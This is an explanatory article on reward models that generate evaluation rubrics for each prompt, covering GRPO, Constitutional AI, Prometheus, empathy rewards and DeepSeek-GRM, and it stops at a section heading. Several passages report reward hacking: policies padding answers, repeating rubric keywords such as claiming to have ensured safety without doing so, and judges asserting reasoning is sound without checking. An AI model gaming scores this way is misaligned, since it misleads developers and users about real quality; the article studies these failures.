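# Reward Models That Write Evaluation Criteria for Each Prompt

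## Reward models, rubrics and where the criteria come from

A reward model scores another AI model's answers during training, so that training can push the scores up. Developers need one for tasks where no program can check the answer. Unit tests can check code and an answer key can check arithmetic, but neither can grade a condolence letter or career advice. For such tasks, some reward models now list what a good answer to each prompt should do, then score answers against that list. Older systems used one list for every prompt or no list at all.

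### How scores train a model

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. The reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy learns only from the score. Reward hacking occurs when it finds a way to raise the score without the improvement that the score should measure. Padding is a familiar example. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), cites evidence that policies can gain reward simply by writing longer answers.

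Many reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. A scalar reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a number and outputs nothing else. Its usual training loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, R the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69; if the better answer leads by two points, it falls to 0.13. Only the gap enters the formula, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Nor does the number give a developer any reason why one answer beat the other. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, warn that such a model may latch on to features that merely accompany good answers in the training pairs, length and formatting among them.

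A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment, from which a program extracts a score. People can inspect the text, and writing it can also improve the judgment. In one comparison in the survey, two reward models with the same base model each chose one of 32 answers to each question from MMLU, an exam benchmark outside their training. The generative model chose correctly 56.1% of the time and the scalar model 53.0%. Generative models are slower because they have to write a passage of text for every score.

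Either kind of reward model can score pointwise, giving each answer its own score, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. Pairwise judging helps when two answers are close in quality. But a full ranking of N answers takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, and the verdicts can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Pointwise scoring takes only N judgments, but the model has to apply the same scale to every answer.

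That last requirement matters a great deal in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes answers like the 8 more likely and answers like the 6 less likely. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, argue for pointwise scoring because a pointwise reward model makes only eight judgments for a group of eight answers, while a pairwise one makes 28 and still needs a rating formula to turn them into scores. Scoring the whole group two points too high does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the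 error, but if the reward model scores a single answer one point too high, the policy learns from the mistake.

### Three steps from answer to reward

A criterion is one stated requirement to check an answer against. A rubric is a set of criteria, often with weights. Scoring by rubric takes three steps: write the criteria, judge the answer on each, combine the scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, assign a component to each step. A rubric generator writes the criteria. A judge, usually a language model, scores the answer on each one. An aggregation rule turns the separate scores into one reward, most simply as a weighted sum:

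reward(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + wₖ·s(cₖ, x, y)

Here c₁ to cₖ are the criteria, w are their weights, and s is the judge's score on one criterion for answer y to prompt x. A single language model can write the criteria and judge the answer in one output, or separate models can do the two tasks.

Each step can fail even when the others work. The generator may leave out the requirement that matters most, the judge may misread a sound criterion, and a plain sum of the scores lets high marks for style offset a factual error. Policies can also exploit a criterion's wording. Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat a rubric's keywords, for example by claiming to have ensured safety, without doing what the keywords describe.

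A fixed rubric is written once and applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to every prompt of a task. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews of scientific papers, includes such a rubric for comparison. This fixed rubric covers the general requirements of the task but cannot adapt to the particular weakness that a review should address. The main method in *ActReview* constructs a rubric for each training example and freezes it before scoring. A judge then marks each requirement from 1 to 5, and the marks are rescaled to between 0 and 1 and combined using weights.

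A prompt-specific rubric applies to a single prompt, conversation or turn of a conversation. Sometimes only the weights vary. For example, warmth may always count, but matter more after bad news than after a question about tax forms. The criteria themselves can also vary, with or without their weights. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) use a mixed design in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, keeping three broad dimensions of empathy fixed while the weights and the detailed criteria under those dimensions change at every turn.

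### An invented example: the failed exam

This example and its scores are made up. A user writes: "I failed the exam again. I really thought I had it this time." The policy samples two replies. The study-plan reply opens with "Sorry to hear that! You'll get it next time" and then lists five numbered steps, including past papers and an earlier bedtime. The listening reply says: "Again, and just when you thought you had it. That's a rotten feeling. Do you want to go over what happened, or leave it for tonight?" A judge scores both replies from 1 to 5 under each of three rubrics.

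| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | Study-plan reply | Listening reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Helpful | 1/3 | 5 | 2 |
| | Clear | 1/3 | 5 | 4 |
| | Warm | 1/3 | 4 | 5 |
| | **Total** | | **4.7** | **3.7** |
| Written for this message | Responds to the failure being a repeated one | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| | Finds out what the user wants before advising | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| | Does not hint that the user was lazy | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
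| | **Total** | | **1.8** | **4.6** |
| Written for this message, with a bad criterion | Responds to the failure being a repeated one | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Assures the user that the next attempt will succeed | 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| | Does not hint that the user was lazy | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| | **Total** | | **4.0** | **2.4** |

Under the fixed rubric, the judge correctly scores the study plan one point higher, because five concrete steps are generally more helpful than a question. But "helpful, clear, warm" doesn't account for the word "again" or the fact that the user hasn't asked for advice. The criteria written for this message account for both, which reverses the ranking.

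The bad criterion reverses the ranking again, putting the study plan ahead by 1.6 points, a wider margin than under the fixed rubric. A generator could easily produce this criterion, since encouraging someone who is discouraged seems sensible. But a policy trained on such scores would learn to promise success that nobody can guarantee. The fixed rubric misses some things, but a person can read its three criteria in a few seconds and argue with them, whereas hardly anyone will read the thousands of rubrics a generator writes in a training run.

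Even the good rubric is a guess about what this user needs, and they may have wanted a plan. The change in ranking shows that the choice of criteria can decide the outcome, but it does not show that the listening reply is better.

### Criteria written before or after the answers

The generator in the example wrote its rubric from the message alone, so the judge can use the same rubric for any number of replies. A generator can instead write response-aware criteria, after seeing the replies that the judge will score.

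The argument for reading the answers before writing criteria is that general criteria can miss an answer's specific omissions or contradictions. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) writes a separate rubric for each pair of question and answer. Human raters compared these rubrics with a static nine-item checklist on 240 pairs, mostly mathematics and other reasoning problems. On a five-point scale, they gave the tailored rubrics 3.97 for relevance, against 3.33 for the checklist, and 4.24 for coverage of likely faults, against 4.03. Because the checklist was tailored to neither the question nor the answer, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing each. *CriticGen* then uses each rubric to revise the answer it was written for, which doesn't require different rubrics to be equally strict.

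Writing separate criteria for each reply can be a serious problem in a GRPO group, because GRPO compares the replies' scores with each other. Suppose a generator reads a reply that offers a study plan and writes the criterion "the steps come in a sensible order", then reads a reply that listens to the user and writes "the closing question leaves the user free to say no". The study plan gets a 4 on its criterion and the listening reply gets a 3 on its own. GRPO subtracts the group mean as though both scores were on the same scale, but the one-point gap may only mean that the first criterion was easier to meet. That error would be damaging because it favors one reply over the others, and subtracting the mean doesn't remove it.

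Response-aware criteria can still be shared by all the answers in a group. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a generator writes weighted criteria from the prompt and the full set of sampled answers, and a judge marks each answer yes or no on each criterion. DeepSeek's reward model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also writes its criteria, which the paper calls principles, from the query and all the answers together. Scores within a group are comparable because every answer is judged on the same criteria. The drawback is that the rubric cannot be written until the answers exist, and a different sample of answers may produce a different rubric.

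Hu and colleagues measured how much it helps to score all answers to a prompt against the same criteria. They had one model, Qwen3-Max, score answers pointwise in three ways: with no instruction to state criteria, with new criteria written for each answer while that answer was visible, and with a single set written from the prompt alone. The figures are accuracies in percent on three benchmarks of ranked answers.

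| Benchmark | Answers per prompt | No stated criteria | Criteria written per answer | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Shared criteria beat per-answer criteria by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points on benchmarks with increasing numbers of answers. This pattern is expected if inconsistent criteria are the problem, but the gaps are small and the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and content.

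Hu and colleagues' training experiment is more persuasive. They built two reward models, one with shared criteria and one without, and used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, by GRPO. A strong language model then judged the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests. In creative writing, the untrained policy scored 14.4. Training with groups of four answers raised the score to 42.9 with shared criteria and 37.6 without. With groups of eight, the scores were 49.1 and 39.9. The gap therefore widened from 5.3 to 9.2 points when each answer was compared with more others, and the uncertainty on each score was only two to three points. The benchmark's other two parts showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

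Criteria written without seeing the answers may miss something good or bad that an answer does. Hu and colleagues therefore let the judge adjust a score for qualities the listed criteria don't cover.

### Two ways to assess a reward model

The cheaper way to test a reward model is to check whether it agrees with known preferences. A benchmark supplies prompts with answers whose ranking is already known, and the reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks the same way. The more expensive way is to train a policy on the reward model's scores and measure how good the policy becomes. Developers care about the policy, but training one for every candidate reward model often costs too much, so published comparisons rely heavily on accuracy.

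A reward model's benchmark accuracy can mislead for several reasons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that a benchmark uses existing answers, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, which may look quite different. Liu, Xu and colleagues also report that a reward model may rank answers well and still train a policy poorly if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores.

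Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the policy trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse.

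Lai and colleagues find the explanation in the written assessments, which they had Gemini 3 Pro compare with a reference explanation of the right verdict. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In their example, which is similar to the exam example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the kind reply to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the kind reply has bullet points. A benchmark counts that verdict as a success, but a policy in training can learn from it to write more bullet points.

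Across the reward models in their study, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policy, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reason was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures call for some caution because they rest on a handful of reward models, several of which the team had trained to give sound reasons. The accuracies on HelpSteer3 also all fell between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to show a strong correlation easily. Accuracy may well matter more over a wider range, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) treats it as necessary but not sufficient for good training. The same paper finds accuracy a better guide to best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks the top answer from a batch and no policy is trained. For training, it advises developers to apply the recipe behind a high-ranking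 reward model in their own set-up rather than download the model itself.

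## Before 2025: fixed principles and fixed rubrics

Before 2025, reward models usually scored responses using criteria written by people, or without any written criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces explicit criteria for language models to the years up to 2023 and names Constitutional AI among the early examples.

### Constitutional AI: people write the principles

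*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human labels for harmful answers with 16 short principles that the researchers wrote to train a harmless assistant. One principle favors whichever of two answers a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. People still labeled answers for helpfulness.

The method has two stages. In the first, a language model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticized each answer according to a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The team trained a new model on the rewrites. In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another language model chose between them according to a randomly drawn principle, and its probabilities for the two answers became the pair's preference label. The team trained a scalar reward model on 182,831 of these pairs and 135,296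 human-labeled pairs about helpfulness, then used its scores to train the policy.

The principles therefore influenced the labels, but the reward model never received them as input. They were also picked at random rather than matched to the prompt. Later reward models are judges that receive the criteria as input when they score, and those criteria are written for each prompt.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policy more harmless than policies trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. Some of that advantage may come from the instructions Bai and colleagues gave the crowdworkers, which were to prefer answers that engage with the request over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. The human labels were collected earlier and probably rewarded evasion.

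### Prometheus: the user supplies the rubric

Anthropic's principles set one standard for everybody. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a judge that applies the standard its user chooses, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss. The user supplies a criterion, a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserves a 5. The judge writes feedback and then gives a score.

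The team wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, along with answers and feedback for every score level. The team trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on the resulting 100,000 examples. So a language model was already writing rubrics in 2023, but only for training data. GPT-4 also started with a rubric and wrote prompts to fit it, whereas a modern rubric generator starts with the prompt.

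On 45 test cases, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, about the same as GPT-4's 0.882. The test left out coding and mathematics, and some of its cases resembled the training data. On Vicuna Bench, a set of general chat questions with handwritten rubrics, Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4's scores was only 0.47. A smaller version of Prometheus reached 0.46. Training it without rubrics lowered the correlation to 0.36, and training it without reference answers lowered it to 0.35, so the reference answers helped about as much as the rubrics.

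Prometheus could only score pointwise. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) added pairwise judging, again under a criterion the user chooses. They trained one judge for each format and then merged their parameters. With Mixtral-8x7B as the base model, the merged judge agreed with human preferences 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 75.3% for a single model trained on both formats together. On FLASK, a benchmark with 12 broad rubrics, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.56, up from 0.45 for the first Prometheus.

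Both versions need a user who knows what to ask for and writes it down. That is manageable for an evaluation with a few dozen rubrics, but not for a training run with thousands of different prompts. Rubric generators later automated this work.

### Critiques without stated criteria

In 2024, language models prompted with a rubric were generally worse than scalar reward models at picking the preferred answer. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches without a rubric. Their reward model reads a prompt and one answer, writes a critique, and then gives the answer a numerical score based on all three.

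Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, produced the training data by choosing the better answer in each pair and critiquing both. The reward model first learned to imitate these critiques. It then wrote its own critiques of the same answers, and the team used these to train it to give the better answer the higher score. Using its own critiques mattered because, after training, the reward model scores answers without the larger model's critiques and relies on the ones it writes.

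Nobody chose the criteria explicitly. The larger model was instructed to give step-by-step feedback on what was correct and incorrect, and otherwise relied on its own standards of quality. In the paper's illustration, an answer about improving reward models loses credit for failing to mention critiques, although no user or developer had set that requirement.

Writing a critique before scoring raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with scalar models built on the same bases. The win rate of answers the models picked as the best of 16 rose less, by 1.84 and 0.89 points respectively. Ankner and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores, so their results don't show whether critiques written separately for each answer would be consistent enough for GRPO.

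DeepSeek's 2025 reward model added the missing step by writing principles before its critique. Some reward models still write only a critique and a verdict, and *EnGRICH* (2026) checks the reasons given by several of them against human feedback. GPT-5.5 turns each human comment into a short checklist and matches the critique's claims to it. A critique that makes five claims and fully matches three of the four points on a checklist scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.67.

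### Two empathy rewards with fixed dimensions

Two projects from this period trained policies on empathy scores. Both used a framework that Ashish Sharma and colleagues published in 2020, which divides written empathy into three parts: expressing warmth or concern (emotional reaction), showing an understanding of what the person feels or has been through (interpretation), and asking about it (exploration). The listening reply in the exam example has all three: "That's a rotten feeling", "Again, and just when you thought you had it", and the question at the end.

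*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes PARTNER, which edits replies that volunteers write on TalkLife, a peer-support platform. Its policy, a small language model, inserts or replaces sentences. The reward is a weighted sum of four terms.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Change in empathy | A classifier's score for the edited reply, from 0 to 6, minus its score for the original | 1.0 |
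| Fluency | The average probability per word under GPT-2, a general language model | 10.0 |
| Coherence | The probability that a new sentence belongs with the sentences around it | 0.1 |
| Specificity | How well the reply can be predicted from the post, and the post from the reply | 0.1 |

The weight of 10 brings the fluency term to about the same scale as the empathy term. PARTNER's edited replies had a perplexity of about 7.4, which gives a fluency term of about 0.14 before weighting and 1.4 after, close to the average empathy gain of 1.6. The team chose the weights by trying 0.1, 1 and 10 for each term, and used the same weights for every post.

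The specificity term is meant to discourage stock phrases. "I understand how you feel" suits almost any post, so nobody could guess the post from it. But the term had little measurable effect. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, was 0.381 with the term and 0.386 without it. Reinforcement learning as a whole made the replies less varied, since the share was 0.424 before it began.

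PARTNER raised empathy by 1.64 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.21 for the best rival system and 0.75 for the same policy before reinforcement learning. The classifier that measured these gains also supplied the reward, so the human comparisons are stronger evidence. Graduate students in clinical psychology preferred PARTNER's replies to those of every rival system for empathy and specificity, but they preferred experts' rewrites to PARTNER's about 80–90% of the time.

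PARTNER's reward always favors more empathy. EmpRL, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, instead rewards the policy for showing as much empathy as a human reference reply. Three classifiers, one for each part of the framework, label a reply's level as none, weak or strong. The reward is

reward = exp( −(L₁ + L₂ + L₃) )

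where each L is the cross-entropy loss for one part, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the reference reply's level. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the three probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is 0.08, whereas a plain average would be 0.63, so two good matches cannot make up for a bad one. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point so that its replies remain fluent.

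EmpRL's three dimensions are fixed, but the target level for each varies with the conversation. For example, if the reference reply asks no question, the policy loses reward for asking one. This makes EmpRL more flexible than PARTNER. However, EmpRL needs a human reply for every training example and treats that reply as ideal.

Ma and colleagues measured how closely each system matched the reference levels and also asked people to rate empathy from 1 to 5.

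| System | Match with reference levels (F1, %) | Human empathy rating |
|---|---|---|
| CASE, an earlier empathy model | 64.7 | 2.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.7 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.8 | 4.19 |
| EmpRL | 69.4 | 3.73 |

EmpRL did well for a model with about 220 million parameters, and its replies matched the reference empathy levels best. However, people rated ChatGPT highest. In direct comparisons with ChatGPT on 100 conversations, EmpRL won 10, lost 44 and tied 46. The match score uses the same classifiers as EmpRL's reward, and a reply that shows more empathy than the reference counts as an error.

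Fixed dimensions remained in use after these projects, for example in PERM, a fixed empathy rubric from 2026.

### The case for fixed rubrics

With a fixed rubric, a 4 for warmth has the same definition for every prompt and throughout training, so developers can plot the average over time, compare two policies, or find the kinds of prompt where warmth is low. This consistency mainly helps the people supervising the training. GRPO doesn't need it because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt.

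A fixed rubric is also easy to inspect and correct. Bai and colleagues note that a short list of principles can be read directly, while nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of human preference labels. When they trained too long on their reward model, the policy became too harsh or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve. A developer who finds the same fault in generated rubrics has to change the generator, because there is no single line to edit.

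The people who write a fixed rubric decide what counts as good, and they may be only a handful of researchers. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in an ad hoc way and that a wider group should redevelop them. The model that applies a principle also has to interpret it, so the people who wrote it have only partial control.

For a narrow task, a few general criteria may be enough. Kim and colleagues trained a second judge on only the 12 broad rubrics from FLASK. On FLASK itself, this judge's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.47 for Prometheus, though it had the advantage of training on FLASK data. On a separate test of human preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 67%, below both Prometheus (79%) and its base model (74%).

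### The case against fixed rubrics

Some criteria don't apply to some prompts. Formality matters in a letter to a boss but not in the answer to an arithmetic problem. A judge that has to score formality in both adds noise to the reward or pushes the policy to answer arithmetic problems formally. A rule that always rewards questions in supportive conversations will reward them even when the user has just asked for a direct answer.

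A fixed rubric can also leave out what matters most. According to Chen and colleagues, *CARMO* (2024), which introduced an early method for generating criteria for each query, proves that any finite fixed set of criteria has zero correlation with some true reward. For example, if the criteria are politeness and brevity, and accuracy is unrelated to either, the scores carry no information about accuracy. But the proof establishes only that such a reward exists, not that a sensible rubric for condolence letters misses what their readers value. In 2026, several teams ran experiments on how much fixed rubrics lose in practice.

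Generated rubrics can have the same gap. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes poor answers getting full marks under two rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the query. One rubric left out an essential factual check, and the other defined a requirement too loosely.

A rubric that rewards signs of understanding in every conversation can also encourage stock phrases, because a policy can learn one sentence that shows understanding and use it everywhere. A judge that reads one reply at a time won't detect the repetition, and human raters may not either. Ma and colleagues found that 47% of ChatGPT's replies followed one pattern, restating the user's emotion and then adding some information, yet ChatGPT had the highest ratings in their study.

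Writing a rubric for each prompt makes it harder for a policy to earn points on every prompt with the same sentence, but the policy can still earn them by including whatever the rubric lists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many criteria were specific to a single question, such as stating a particular fact about blood plasma in pregnancy. Criteria requiring specific statements carried 49% of the weight, while constraints such as not inventing information carried 5%. By the end of training, the policy won comparisons on completeness but lost on every other dimension, including overall quality.

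## April 2025: DeepSeek's reward model that writes its own principles

In April 2025, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, presented a reward model that writes criteria for each set of answers and scores the answers against them. *CARMO* had already generated criteria for each query in 2024. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their model to write the criteria, and several later papers compare their own reward models with it.

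*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* has two aims. The first is to build a generalist reward model, one that can score answers to any kind of request. The second is inference-time scaling, which means improving the scores by using more computation on each judgment instead of training a larger model. Principles, the paper's word for criteria, help with both aims because they can fit whatever the user asked for, and a model that writes different principles on each attempt can judge the same answers many times and combine the results. The team named the model DeepSeek-GRM, short for generative reward model.

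### A pilot with self-written and filtered principles

Before training anything, the team checked whether principles help a judge, using two sets of test items. The first is Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with chat questions where the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one. The second comes from the PPE benchmark and tests instruction following with requirements that a program can verify.

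GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma-2-27B scored the answers with no principles, with principles they had written themselves, and with filtered principles. To make the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times for each item, and the team kept the principles that led to the right verdict. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | Instruction following |
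|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| | Self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| | Self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that principles a model writes for itself barely help, while good principles help a lot. The GPT-4o results fit the first conclusion, since it did slightly worse on both sets with its own principles. The Gemma results fit it less well, since that model gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard from principles it had written without any special training.

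The second conclusion depends on a filter that nobody could use in practice, because the team selected principles using the correct verdict for the same item that the judge would score next. A principle that led GPT-4o to the right answer may also reveal that answer. If only one of two replies contains a worked example, the principle "includes a worked example" would lead the judge to choose that reply, whether or not the user wanted an example. Gemma also received principles from a stronger model, so its extra four points on Chat Hard don't come from filtering alone. The pilot shows that better principles could raise accuracy, but not how much a model could gain by writing its own principles unaided.

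But it did suggest a way to train one. If developers can identify useful principles by whether they lead to the right verdict, they can have a model write many judgments, reinforce those that end in the right verdict, and hope that the principles improve too.

### From principles to scores

Given a prompt x and answers y₁ to yₙ, DeepSeek-GRM writes a single passage in three parts:

principles = p(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

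critique = r(x, y₁, …, yₙ, principles)

S₁, …, Sₙ = the scores at the end of the critique

The same network computes both p and r. Each score S is a whole number from 1 to 10. In the pilot, the judge received the principles as input, but here the model generates them as part of its output, so training can change how it writes them.

The prompt that DeepSeek published with the model begins with four general criteria: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. It describes what earns 9–10, 6–8, 3–5 and 1–2 points on each. The model must then state further criteria specific to the query, assign weights to the criteria, compare the answers, and give each answer an overall score. DeepSeek-GRM therefore combines a short fixed rubric with a prompt-specific one, at least when developers use the published prompt.

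For the failed-exam message, the model might add "addresses the fact that the user has failed before, 40%" and "finds out what the user wants before advising, 30%", leaving 30% for the general criteria. It might then compare the study-plan reply with the listening reply and score them 4 and 8. The model writes both the weights and the overall scores as text, and the program reads only the final scores, without calculating them from the weights. A person therefore can't verify that a criterion given a weight of 40% counted for that much.

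These principles are response-aware, but the model applies them to every answer in the prompt, which keeps the scores comparable for GRPO. An answer's score still depends on which other answers are in the prompt. If the exam example had a third reply, the listening reply might drop from 8 to 6 even though its text was the same. The model could also form a preference while reading the answers and then write principles that justify it.

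Liu and colleagues chose this design partly because the same format works for one answer, two, or a whole group. DeepSeek-GRM gives each answer its own score, so it can rate a single answer, which a reward model that only compares pairs can't do. In the terms of the first section, it scores pointwise, even though it reads the answers together.

According to DeepSeek's notes on the released model, simple queries with two answers tend to produce short and fairly fixed principles. More complex queries, or sets of four or more answers, produce more detailed and flexible principles with longer critiques. This may be sensible, since a simple factual question hardly needs an elaborate rubric. But benchmarks made of answer pairs may therefore be a poor test of how well the model tailors its principles.

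### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

The team trained DeepSeek-GRM with a method they call Self-Principled Critique Tuning. The main version has 27 billion parameters and starts from Gemma-2-27B, while a smaller version with 16 billion starts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. During training, the model first imitates selected judgments by another model and then learns from its own judgments.

#### Rejective fine-tuning

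The first stage started with prompts whose best answer was already known. An older DeepSeek model, V2.5, judged the answers to each prompt three times, each time writing principles, a critique and scores. A judgment counted as correct if it scored the best answer higher than every other answer.

The team discarded every incorrect judgment. They also discarded items where all three judgments were correct, since these were too easy to teach the model much. This left correct judgments of items that V2.5 sometimes got wrong.

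With this procedure, V2.5 never reached the right verdict on some items. For those, the team used hinted sampling, in which the prompt reveals which answer is best. V2.5 then wrote one judgment for each, and the team kept it if the scores agreed with the hint.

When a hint gives V2.5 the best answer, it can reach the correct verdict without evaluating the answers. For example, if two answers solve an equation differently and the hint names the second as best, V2.5 can write that the second derivation is sound and give it a 9 without checking any of its steps. The judgment passes the filter, and DeepSeek-GRM then learns from it to assert that a derivation is sound instead of checking it. Liu and colleagues found such shortcuts in the hinted judgments, especially on reasoning tasks.

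Training on the hinted judgments still helped. After the first stage, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8% over four benchmark scores described below. Leaving out the hinted judgments lowered this average to 68.0%, leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4%, and leaving out both lowered it to 66.1%.

General instruction data mattered more than either kind. The first stage used 186,000 selected judgments alongside 1.07 million general instruction examples, which teach a model to respond to all sorts of requests and don't involve scoring. Without the general examples, the average fell to 63.3%. Removing them was a drastic change because they made up 85% of the training set, but the result suggests that a generative reward model depends heavily on being a capable language model.

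#### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In the second stage DeepSeek-GRM wrote its own judgments and learned from the results by GRPO. The reward model here takes the place that the policy has in ordinary training, and the output to be scored is a judgment. A fixed rule supplies the reward:

reward = +1 if the best answer gets the highest score, with no tie

reward = −1 otherwise

For an item with only one answer, the score has to match that answer's label. The 237,000 training items came from public collections of preference data and mathematics problems.

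Suppose the model writes four judgments of the failed-exam replies, and the listening reply is labeled as the better one. Three judgments score it higher and one scores the study plan higher, so the rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, which gives each correct judgment an advantage of +0.58 and the incorrect one −1.73. Training makes the full text of the correct judgments, including their principles, more likely and the text of the incorrect one less likely. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the item.

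The rule rewards or penalizes a principle only through the verdict at the end of the same passage. Any collection of preference pairs can therefore serve as training data, and nobody has to write or grade a rubric. But the rule can't distinguish a good principle from a harmless one that happened to precede a correct verdict. With two answers, a model that ignored its principles and guessed would still earn +1 about half the time. Over many items, principles that help should precede correct verdicts more often than those that don't, but training doesn't push the model to improve or drop a principle that has no effect on the verdict.

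The results of Lai and colleagues, described in the first section, suggest that this is a problem in practice. They found unsound reasons behind a large share of correct verdicts in two other generative reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested a remedy by training a reward model on people's written feedback on the answers as well as on the verdict. This model judged more accurately than generative models with the same base that were rewarded only for the verdict.

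DeepSeek's rule also gives no credit for following the required format. The team relied instead on a strong penalty for drifting from the model produced by the first stage. With a weaker penalty, the model became biased toward certain kinds of prompt.

Reinforcement learning raised the average from 68.8% to 69.9%. It helped more when the model had been trained only on general examples, without the selected judgments, raising the average from 66.1% to 68.7%. A model can therefore learn most of this skill from feedback on whether its own attempts are right or wrong, without example judgments to imitate.

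### Voting over sampled principles

A language model can write its most probable text, which is the same each time, or sample its words at random, which gives a different judgment on every run. DeepSeek-GRM uses random sampling to judge the same answers repeatedly. Each run writes new principles, a new critique and new scores. The final score of an answer is the sum of its scores over all k runs:

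final score of answer i = Sᵢ,₁ + Sᵢ,₂ + … + Sᵢ,ₖ

The team shuffled the order of the answers before each run, because a judge may favor an answer for its position.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why this should help. Each set of principles reflects one perspective on the answers, so many sets together should come closer to a complete view. Summing the scores also allows finer distinctions. A single run can give only ten different scores, so two good answers may easily both get an 8. The sum of 32 runs can be anything from 32 to 320, so ties become rare.

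In this invented example, three runs score two answers.

| Run | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| **Sum of all three** | **20** | **19** |
| **Sum without run 2** | **15** | **11** |

Answer A wins by a single point, although two of the three runs score it higher. The paper calls the procedure voting, but a run with a wide gap between its scores has more influence than a run with a narrow one. If run 3 had given 7 and 6, B would have won by 20 to 19 even though only one run scored it higher. The extra influence makes sense if a wide gap reflects a clear difference between the answers, but it does harm if the run happened to write an odd principle and then applied it severely.

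#### The meta reward model

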